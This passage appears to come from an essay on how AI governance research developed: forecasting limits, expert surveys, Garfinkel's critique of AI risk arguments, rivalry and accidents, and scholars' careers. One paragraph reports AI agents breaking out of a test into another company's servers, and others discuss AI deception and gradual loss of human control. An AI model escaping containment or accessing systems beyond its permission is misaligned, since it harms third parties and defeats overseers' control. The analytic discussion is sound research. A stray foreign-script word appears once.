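People can also choose analogies that suit their views. Those who fear an AI race can cite July 1914, while those who don't can cite the Cold War, in which two heavily armed rivals never used nuclear weapons against each other. In Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), Garfinkel guessed that if the Cold War were replayed many times with small changes, the superpowers would use nuclear weapons on each other at least one time in ten. If he is right, the peaceful outcome is weak evidence that the rivalry was safe, but his estimate is also a judgment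 that nobody can check.

Experts have a poor record of forecasting politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Forecasts of AI have not obviously been better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a RAND report, cites a study of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, which found the experts' predictions "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

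In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell also criticizes the origins of the *AI 2027* scenario, which he traces to two writers of speculative fiction. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterward. H. P. Lovecraft invented the shoggoths, servants that rebel against their makers. Farrell thinks the scenario's technical-looking arguments rest on these images, and that excitement about them draws attention away from what AI is already doing to society.

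This objection is weaker than Tetlock's, because an idea can come from fiction and still be right. But it is a fair warning about why some scenarios persuade people. A vivid story with dates and characters can seem more probable than a vague one, even though every added detail is another thing that has to come true.

### The case for not waiting

The usual reply is that the data would arrive too late. A sample of nuclear wars could show how AI affects nuclear crises, but only after the wars had happened. Dafoe argued that if people cannot confidently rule out a large danger, some research and policy effort should go into it, as part of a portfolio that also covers other risks. Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planning, in which officers prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

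Tetlock's results are also a problem for skeptics, because expecting nothing unusual to happen is a forecast too. Extrapolating a trend is not always reliable either, although it was more accurate than Tetlock's experts. Dafoe's example was *Frostbite*, an old Atari video game. From 2013 to mid-2015, AI systems could barely play it, and extrapolating from their scores would have put human-level play sometime between 2050 and 2100. They reached that level by the end of 2015. Dafoe acknowledged that progress on some other games had been steadier, so the example shows only that a trend can change suddenly.

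Still, urgency does not guarantee that early work will be useful. Garfinkel asked what someone in 1750 who foresaw the Industrial Revolution could have done to make the year 2000 better, and had no clear answer. Genetic engineering is a more encouraging case. Scientists met in the 1970s to discuss its ethics, well before the technology had much effect, and some of the norms they agreed on have lasted, though parts are now out of date.

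As a compromise, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments decide now which observations would make them change their plans. One of their examples is an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. Governments could then act on evidence without waiting for a disaster, but someone would still have to speculate about which signs matter.

### Sorting out the questions

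Carrick Flynn, who worked with Dafoe at Oxford, described the field's early task as "disentangling" research. A question such as "Will AI cause a war?" combines several others, including whether AI will change what weapons can do, what leaders believe about those weapons, and how much time they have to decide. Each needs different evidence. Clarke and Whittlestone did this kind of work when they tried to clarify what structural risk means.

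Disentangling can show that two people who seem to disagree are answering different questions, but it can't answer those questions. The work is also hard to judge, because a neat set of categories may not help anyone. In 2018, Dafoe considered disentangling the field's highest priority, though difficult to do on a large scale. He also thought researchers had already identified enough clear questions for historians, economists and IR scholars to start on more ordinary projects.

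One such project was to study historical cases. Dafoe suggested the physics laboratory CERN, the International Space Station, international research on nuclear fusion and the 1946 Baruch Plan. A case can show in detail how something happened, and so prove that it is possible, but it is much less useful for working out how often it happens. Dafoe said that the Baruch Plan was not a clean natural experiment, because he largely blamed Stalin for its failure. If Stalin would have rejected any plan, its failure is weak evidence about whether two less suspicious governments could control a dangerous technology together.

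Formal models, by contrast, leave out most of the detail but make their assumptions explicit, so a critic can change one and see what follows. Stafford and colleagues varied the assumptions in their model and found that a close race can be safer than an uneven one under some conditions and more dangerous under others. The model cannot establish which conditions hold in the real world, and a reader who remembers only the equations may forget that nobody has measured their inputs.

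### Asking researchers and the public

Surveys at least produce new data. Katja Grace, Dafoe, Zhang and two others ran one of the best known in 2016, asking researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines would outperform people at every task. The 352 who replied disagreed widely, and Dafoe summarized their answers as about a 10% chance within ten years and a 30% chance within 25. He cautioned that people who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it. According to GovAI, the article reporting the survey was the 16th most discussed of 2017 by one measure of online attention.

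Among earlier surveys, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that experts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Grace has repeated her survey with other colleagues, and the 2023 version had 2,778 respondents.

That was still the latest large survey of experts when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026. They report that prediction markets, which combine many people's forecasts, and models that project trends in computing power now give earlier dates for AGI, in the 2030s.

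| Survey | Milestone | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machines better than people at every task | About 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Same | 2047 |

Müller and Bostrom used a lower threshold, machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, so their dates are not directly comparable with the others. The most striking change came between 2022 and 2023, when the median moved 13 years closer. The older dates are now mainly useful as a record of what researchers once believed.

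Answers also depend heavily on the question. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines taking over all human labor was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines outperforming humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires businesses to adopt AI as well as researchers to build it. But they also found that rewording a question about the same milestone could move the answer by 10 to 15 years. None of these AGI forecasts has come due, so nobody can use them to judge which respondents to trust.

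Estimates of the danger are even less settled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey answered a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

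When people attending a public event at Harvard answered a similar question, their median was around 50%. They had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers' survey. The comparison is a good reason to check who answered before quoting any such figure. The 2023 survey does show that concern about extinction was not confined to a few philosophers in Oxford. This doesn't show that the concern is justified, but it matters to a political scientist whose colleagues think the subject is science fiction.

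Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. About 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% agreed that AI and robots needed careful management. Political scientists often use surveys like this, and governments can learn from them what voters might accept, but they are poor evidence about the technology. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant work better than people by 2028. That was decades earlier than AI researchers predicted, but Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI companies now expect AGI within one to four years. The public's forecast may prove more accurate than the researchers' without having been better informed.

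### Garfinkel's doubts

Some of the sharpest criticism of speculation came from inside the Oxford group. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview in which Garfinkel goes through the case that a very capable AI would destroy humanity by accident. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had made the best-known versions of this argument. Garfinkel had found *Superintelligence* convincing when he first read it, and it was his main reason for taking up the subject.

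He now thought these arguments relied on vague concepts, such as "optimization power", and on toy examples. Many of them involved a single system that suddenly became far more capable than anything before it. If progress were gradual, people would probably notice deception and other faults in weaker systems first. Another premise was that human wishes are too subtle to explain to a machine. But machine learning systems can recognize faces, even though nobody can write down exact rules for that either.

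Another argument was that most of the goals an AI could have would lead it to harm people. Garfinkel answered that most possible ways to build an airplane leave at least one window open, yet airplanes don't fly with open windows because engineers don't pick designs at random. This is a good reply to an argument that only counts possibilities, but an engineer can see an open window, while AI developers might not notice a harmful goal. Garfinkel's answer therefore depends on progress being gradual enough for developers to notice such goals in time, and he agreed that his objections would be weaker if progress came in large jumps.

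He compared the case to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and missing steps. The theorem might still be true, but nobody should treat it as proved. His estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe had fallen about tenfold. He wanted more people to investigate the risk, and he was uncomfortable that so much money and so many career changes depended on one book and a few blog posts.

Garfinkel also applied his standards to the political arguments. He said claims about AI and war often appeared in short commentaries, and he wanted researchers to check them against history. He wasn't sure that AI would be more destabilizing than hypersonic missiles over the next couple of decades.

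Garfinkel gave an example of how existing social science could help without any data on advanced AI. The safety researcher Paul Christiano had argued that people might gradually lose control to AI systems whose aims differed from their own. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this was a principal-agent problem, and that research on such problems gives no reason to think a smarter agent is a worse one. A clever mechanic, for example, is not obviously more likely to cheat a customer. The exchange ended after a few posts. Garfinkel thought someone should review the research thoroughly and check whether Hanson had correctly described both it and Christiano's argument.

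By 2023, Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from unsafe AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he said on Hear This Idea was lower than most people in the field would estimate. He had also become more specific about the older arguments. Some of them imagined an AI rewriting its own code and instantly becoming smarter, but modern systems improve mainly through long training on large amounts of data and computing power. He still thought unsafe AI should be the top priority for people concerned with AI's lasting effects, because he could see how more safety work might help. He considered some other harms more likely, including damage to democracy from automated policing and the falling value of human labor, but found it harder to see what anyone could do about them.

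Garfinkel expected that closer study would probably make people less worried, as he thought it had with climate change as a threat to humanity's survival. This was not a reason to lower his estimate at once, because a small chance of a large increase could offset the likely decrease. Someone who puts the risk at 4%, for example, might expect a nine in ten chance of revising it to 1% and a one in ten chance of revising it to 31%, which averages out to 4%. The small chance of finding a much higher risk is also why the study is worth doing. His GovAI staff profile still lists the difficulty of forecasting risks from technology among his research subjects.

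### Does rivalry cause accidents?

The claim that competition makes AI more accident-prone is a good test of these methods because it is central to the structural perspective and seems measurable. The few leading AI developers all compete with each other, so researchers have no comparison group without close rivals, and they cannot assign rivals at random as an ideal experiment would.

Serious accidents are also rare. Suppose rivalry doubles a developer's annual chance of one, from 2% to 4%. A standard test would need about 1,140 years of combined records from developers with rivals, and as many from developers without them, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten companies would take more than a century to supply either set. Near misses would be more practical to study. If rivalry raised the annual chance of one from 20% to 40%, about 80 years of combined records from each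 group would be enough.

Other methods answer parts of the question:

| Method | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics from another industry | Whether accidents rose there as competition increased | Whether AI is similar enough |
| A historical case | How pressure from rivals reached the people who made a decision | How often the same pressure did no harm |
| A formal model | When rivals would gain by cutting safety | Whether those conditions hold |
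| A survey of AI researchers | Whether they feel pressure to hurry | Whether hurrying causes accidents |
| A survey of the public | Whether voters would accept slower progress | How large the danger is |
| An experiment | Whether people take more risks against a rival | Whether companies act like the players |

The first step, before any of these, is to separate the different meanings of key terms. "Rivalry" might mean having many competitors, having one close behind, or only believing that one is close. "Accident" might mean a chatbot making up facts or a catastrophe.

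Garfinkel's example comes from early 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot with its Bing search engine and openly described it as a threat to Google's dominance in search. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then hurried to develop its own chatbot, Bard. Garfinkel had no inside information, but he thought competition had made both companies move faster than they otherwise would have, even though their systems still frequently made things up. The timing and Microsoft's public statements support his view.

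The harm in this case was modest, however, so it doesn't show that companies would accept a much greater danger for the same reason. Garfinkel could not imagine two American companies releasing systems that they believed had a 50% chance of killing everyone. He thought they would ask the government to stop them both. He found it easier to believe that a company would dismiss a speculative 0.25% chance of catastrophe. He thought the pressure could be stronger between countries, because the loser may have to fear an army. No past case shows at what level of risk between 0.25% and 50% competition would stop affecting people's judgment.

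### What incidents and experiments have added

Garfinkel told Hear This Idea that the field had long suffered from a gap between the systems people feared and the systems that existed. Around 2016, researchers could study AlphaGo, which had almost no practical consequences, or the algorithms that choose Facebook posts, but it was hard to see either as a preview of a catastrophe. He thought the gap had begun to close by 2023.

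After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, researchers no longer had to rely on thought experiments to ask whether AI agents could attack another company. The incident is evidence about what AI systems can do and how well their developers contain them, but it does not show whether OpenAI would have contained its agents better if it had no competitors.

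Early accounts of an incident can also mislead. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents, attracted a lot of attention. Sarma and colleagues report that security researchers then found people had directed much of the activity. Anyone who had already cited Moltbook as an example of AI agents organizing themselves would have had to withdraw the claim.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can decide what to compare. In a 2025 trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, the evaluation group METR had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. They were 19% slower with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Those tools are now old, so the result does not show how AI affects programmers today. It is still a reason to be cautious about surveys, because the programmers were wrong about whether the tools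 had sped up or slowed down their own work.

Similar experiments could test parts of the structural argument. Researchers could easily repeat Fernández Domingos and Han's race game with an extra group that plays without a rival. They can also run an AI agent through the same situation hundreds of times, telling it in half of the runs that a competitor is about to finish. That would provide the kind of comparison that empirical political scientists want, but only about the agent. Executives and officials still usually decide whether to release a system early, and researchers can't rerun a国际 crisis such as the Cuban Missile Crisis to see how faster computers would have changed it.

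To study the companies themselves, researchers would need records of near misses, tests that staff cut short, and what competitors were doing at the time. The companies hold most of that information. Sarma and colleagues want companies to keep standard records of how much AI is speeding up their own research, but expect individual companies to hesitate to share them because of competitive pressure and fear of regulators. A company would have even more reason to withhold records of its near misses, so the competition that researchers want to study may also prevent them from getting the data.

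## The careers these scholars made

AI companies hold most of the records that researchers would need to study near misses, and one way to see those records is to work for one of the companies. Some of the scholars who took up AI governance joined AI companies, while others went to universities, think tanks or government. Dafoe thought it mattered where they worked. In 2020 he estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than its findings, such as experts whom decision-makers would trust.

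### Papers or people

Dafoe reasoned backward from a high-stakes decision about AI that a chief executive, a general or a head of state will someday make. In his view, today's research is useful if it leaves behind something that helps that person choose well.

In what Dafoe called the product model, research is valuable mainly for the answer it gives to a question. This model suits vaccine research during a pandemic, when everybody knows what the product should be. Dafoe thought researchers also had self-interested reasons to encourage this view, since grant applications need a concrete promise and careers depend on publications. His field-building model also includes the expertise, reputations and contacts researchers gain, and the junior people they train and place in jobs. He thought findings made up a larger share of the value in technical safety research than in governance research,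 but still less than half.

The two models can lead a funder to opposite choices. Suppose a consultant could write a paper worth 30 units but would train nobody, while a group of doctoral students would write a paper worth 20 and gain skills and contacts worth another 80. The funder would choose the consultant under the product model, by 30 to 20, and the students under the field-building model, by 100 to 30.

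Dafoe's main example was the attempt to control nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee some of their dangers. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that Wells could not have known, including spying, quarrels over Eastern Europe, the rules of the new United Nations and the personalities of a few men. Dafoe predicted that any detailed plan for the international control of AI would fail if written many years in advance. Trying to write one would still teach people a lot, and some of them might later be present when governments negotiated.

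The same history shows how this could go wrong. General Groves also had access to American officials, and he helped convince them that their monopoly on the bomb would last a long time. Experts with access have as much influence when they are wrong as when they are right, so a field that mainly produces trusted people has to be careful about whom it teaches others to trust.

The 80% figure is also just Dafoe's guess, and he ran a group that trained people. The estimate depends on how well expertise carries over from one problem to another. One reader of his essay asked why a single field should include both people preparing for a crash program to build superintelligence and people working on inequality, since knowing the history of nuclear weapons is little help in understanding inequality. Another replied that it was too early to specialize because nobody yet knew which problems were most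 pressing. That was reasonable in 2020, but Dafoe expected the product model to fit better as problems became clearer and more urgent, and by 2025 companies and lawmakers were asking GovAI for help with particular policies. By his own reasoning, findings should now make up more of the value than when he made the estimate.

A political scientist might object more strongly that the model mixes scholarship with advocacy. Dafoe listed, as one benefit of research, giving authority and prestige to people with "thoughtful perspectives on long term risks from AI". Scholars normally hope that authority will follow from good findings, whatever they are. If a funder chooses people partly for their views and then pays for the research that makes them credible, someone who concludes that the long-term risks are small may have trouble getting hired, however good her work is.

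Dafoe's essay contains a partial answer. He thought most people should still concentrate on doing good research, because the other benefits depend on it. He compared this to governments that award science grants on merit but justify the spending partly by the trained scientists and new businesses that result. The comparison is fair but limited, because physics departments do not usually hope to give their students a particular worry. Garfinkel's career is better evidence that the Oxford group could tolerate dissent. In 2020 he publicly cut his estimate of the risk from unsafe AI about tenfold, and a year later he was running the group.

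### Ways into the field

In 2018 Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that his group was struggling to build a "career pipeline". He had just had lunch in London with a table full of talented people who wanted to help but didn't know how. He advised newcomers to look over the research and ask what they were good at, what interested them, and which community of scholars or policymakers they would feel comfortable in. He advised them against trying to find the single most important problem.

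People already familiar with IR soon had a reading list to work from. Zwetsloot compiled *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018) after running a two-week boot camp at Yale that May. He intended it for people new to both subjects, AI people who wanted to learn IR, and IR people who wanted to work on AI. Each group could skip what it already knew. An IR student would already have read much of the theory, such as Jervis on the security dilemma and Powell on commitment problems, and could go straight to Scharre's book on autonomous weapons or the assigned chapters of *Superintelligence*.

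Zwetsloot noted that almost none of the theoretical readings mentioned AI, and he suggested pausing occasionally to imagine how each problem would look if AI were involved. Readers would then be doing for themselves the kind of translation that Dafoe was recommending to doctoral students. Zwetsloot also admitted that the list had gaps. It was heavily Western and included little on economic competition or domestic politics, so a newcomer who relied on it would have learned mostly about arms control and races.

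Scholars needed funding as well as a reading list. In 2018, GovAI reported that FHI had announced scholarships for doctoral students at Oxford and a Research Scholars Program, and it hoped both would bring in more researchers. These programs gave people time and colleagues, but they could take only a few, and FHI closed in 2024.

Online courses reached many more people but covered governance in far less depth. A recent group had about 150 participants, according to *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), while GovAI had about five full-time researchers in 2018. The organizers expected the course to be most useful to people with technical backgrounds. Governance took up one of its seven main weeks, with about two hours of core reading that included Dafoe's essay on field-building.

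A separate governance course followed. In *AI Governance Course*, its organizers explained that nobody offered a broad introduction to the field that could take many people and covered careers. They planned eight weeks of reading and discussion, plus a four-week project. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* credits experts at GovAI and the University of Cambridge with helping design a later curriculum, which took around five hours a week.

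It is harder to establish how many students read Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article. One commenter on Krueger's post remembered it from AGI Safety Fundamentals, but it was not among the core readings announced in 2021. It is also missing from *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), in which a participant listed the governance course's readings. A later version of the technical course still used the article's categories, asking participants how worried they were about misuse, structural and accident risks.

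The 2023 list also shows how little IR a newcomer needed by then. The readings took about eleven and a half hours, including 100 minutes on international agreements and 75 on career advice. One item was an overview of basic models of governments and international cooperation, material that a graduate student in IR would spend months on. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* (2023) still advertised the course's links to the Oxford group, naming Garfinkel among those who advised on it. Dafoe's writing has also stayed in use, and another course gave its students a reformatted copy of the 2022 chapter in autumn 2025.

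BlueDot Impact now claims more than 6,000 alumni and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the United Nations and NATO among their employers, but it doesn't say how many work at each. Some may have had their jobs before the course, which takes less than 30 hours and is partly for professionals already working in government, law or technology.

### Where people went

The field's early members and their contemporaries took quite different paths:

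| Person | Earlier work | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ding | China's AI plans, for the Oxford group | Assistant professor at George Washington University |
| Robert Trager | IR theory and diplomacy | International Governance Lead at GovAI |
| Ben Garfinkel | Physics, mathematics and philosophy | Executive director of GovAI |
| Allan Dafoe | The causes of war, at Yale | Senior director at Google DeepMind |
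| Heather Roff | Autonomous weapons, at the University of Denver | An AI company, then a Johns Hopkins laboratory and the Brookings Institution |
| Rob Reich | Ethics and technology, at Stanford | Adviser to the US government |
| Jason Matheny | Research at FHI | The Biden administration |

Garfinkel had no training in political science when he started. Reich and Matheny reached government by routes that had little to do with the structural argument.

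Some of these changes are also visible in reading lists. In 2018 Zwetsloot assigned an article by Trager on diplomacy as background theory. By 2023 the governance course's reading list included a paper on international institutions for AI that Trager had co-written. The same list included a 2021 piece by Zwetsloot on competition for technical talent, a different subject from the arms control he had been teaching at Yale.

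Jeffrey Ding's career suggests that a university could reward this work. His George Washington University page lists a fellowship at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation before his current job, and publications in established journals such as *Security Studies*. He also writes a newsletter, with more than 12,000 subscribers, that translates Chinese discussions of AI. But his book takes up an old question in IR, much as Dafoe had advised students to do, and scholars whose questions fit the field less neatly had a harder time.

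### Why Roff left

Roff was one of them. In her farewell post on Duck of Minerva, she described herself as sitting uncomfortably between scholarship and advocacy. She had spoken about autonomous weapons at the United Nations and advised several governments and their armed forces. She wrote that her colleagues congratulated scholars for studying an international meeting but condemned them for taking part in it.

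Suppose a professor has 22 weeks a year for research and spends four of them preparing for and attending two UN meetings. If a tenure committee counts only articles, she will look about 18% less productive than a colleague who spent all 22 weeks on research, even if governments took her advice.

Roff had a similar complaint about interdisciplinary work. She wrote that political scientists praised it "except when we need to hire or tenure it". Someone who works between two fields has to satisfy the critics in both. Her own subject drew on ethics, law, engineering and the study of war, so she was in a good position to notice this.

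Roff's post is one person's account, and she did not say that a tenure committee had driven her out. Her more positive reason for leaving was that she had been thinking hard about how AI would change life in peace and war. She also thought political scientists' best data sets were tiny compared with those of Google, Facebook or Baidu. A colleague replied that the discipline was changing in the ways she wanted, but perhaps too slowly to keep people like her.

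Roff's remedy was to give scholars credit for policy work, which would change what ambitious scholars do. The value of that work is hard to measure, though. Other specialists can check an article's evidence, but it may take years to learn whether testimony at the UN did any good, and a committee might simply reward whoever supported the most popular cause. Still, giving policy work no credit is also a judgment about its value, and probably a worse one.

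### What a company job costs

Roff herself pointed out the first drawback when she told readers that her new job would not let her blog as freely. The public would hear fewer of her opinions just as she was about to learn much more about the subject.

A job can also change what a scholar works on. Dafoe helped write one of the main models of AI races, published in 2022 after he had moved to DeepMind. When he later recommended this kind of research to a reader, he credited "Robert Trager, formerly myself, and others". In 2025 he co-authored the Google DeepMind paper that left structural risks out of its scope. That limit is sensible for a company's safety plan, but his 2018 agenda had treated the institutions that might reduce such risks as a central subject. A scholar outside the company would be freer to ask whether it should be racing at all.

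Neither example shows that Google stopped him from saying anything. He has continued to talk in public about collective action problems, the balance between attack and defense, and whether advanced AI systems would cooperate better than people do. New employees in any organization also drop old projects because they have less time.

The loss looks larger under the field-building model, because researchers who change jobs take their expertise with them, even though their papers remain available. If 80% of the value of a research program is in its people and their connections, a company that hires them gets most of what the grants paid for. GovAI had some experience of this, since its work on relations between states had depended heavily on Dafoe and Ding.

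The scholars who left could reply that they still use their expertise. Roff argued that technology companies badly needed people who understood politics and could question assumptions, and that scholars had a duty to improve the world as well as describe it. Dafoe argued in his 2020 essay that anyone who expected superintelligence soon should concentrate on helping the groups most likely to build it. That argument also supports his own later move, since it is hard to help those groups from a political science department.

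The strength of this reply depends on whether companies act on the advice. Outsiders can seldom tell, because they often can't see a company's records and the people who can see them often can't publish them. Even if an adviser inside a company prevented a disaster, outsiders might not notice.

Some researchers outside the companies still scrutinize them. Although Dafoe is a GovAI affiliate, GovAI's researchers raised concerns in 2025 about clauses like Google DeepMind's, which let a developer relax its safeguards if others do. GovAI doesn't take money from private companies, which probably made the criticism easier to publish. But it depends on foundations for funding, so it isn't fully independent either.

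Each scholar's decision to join an AI company can be reasonable even when the combined result is bad. An expert may be right that she would do more good inside a company than as one more critic outside it. But if all the experts join for this reason, nobody outside will know enough to judge what the companies say about themselves, and one professor who turns down a job can't prevent that.

Scholars can also leave companies, which helps a little, though they may still have secrets to keep. Roff later worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and at Brookings. Others can advise government while keeping a university post. Rob Reich, who teaches a course on AI governance at Stanford with Nathaniel Persily, a co-chair of the American Political Science Association's task force on AI, took public service leave in 2024–25 to advise the US government. An adviser on leave is freer to disagree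 with the people he advises because he has a permanent job to go back to. Dafoe had no such arrangement when he left Oxford for DeepMind.
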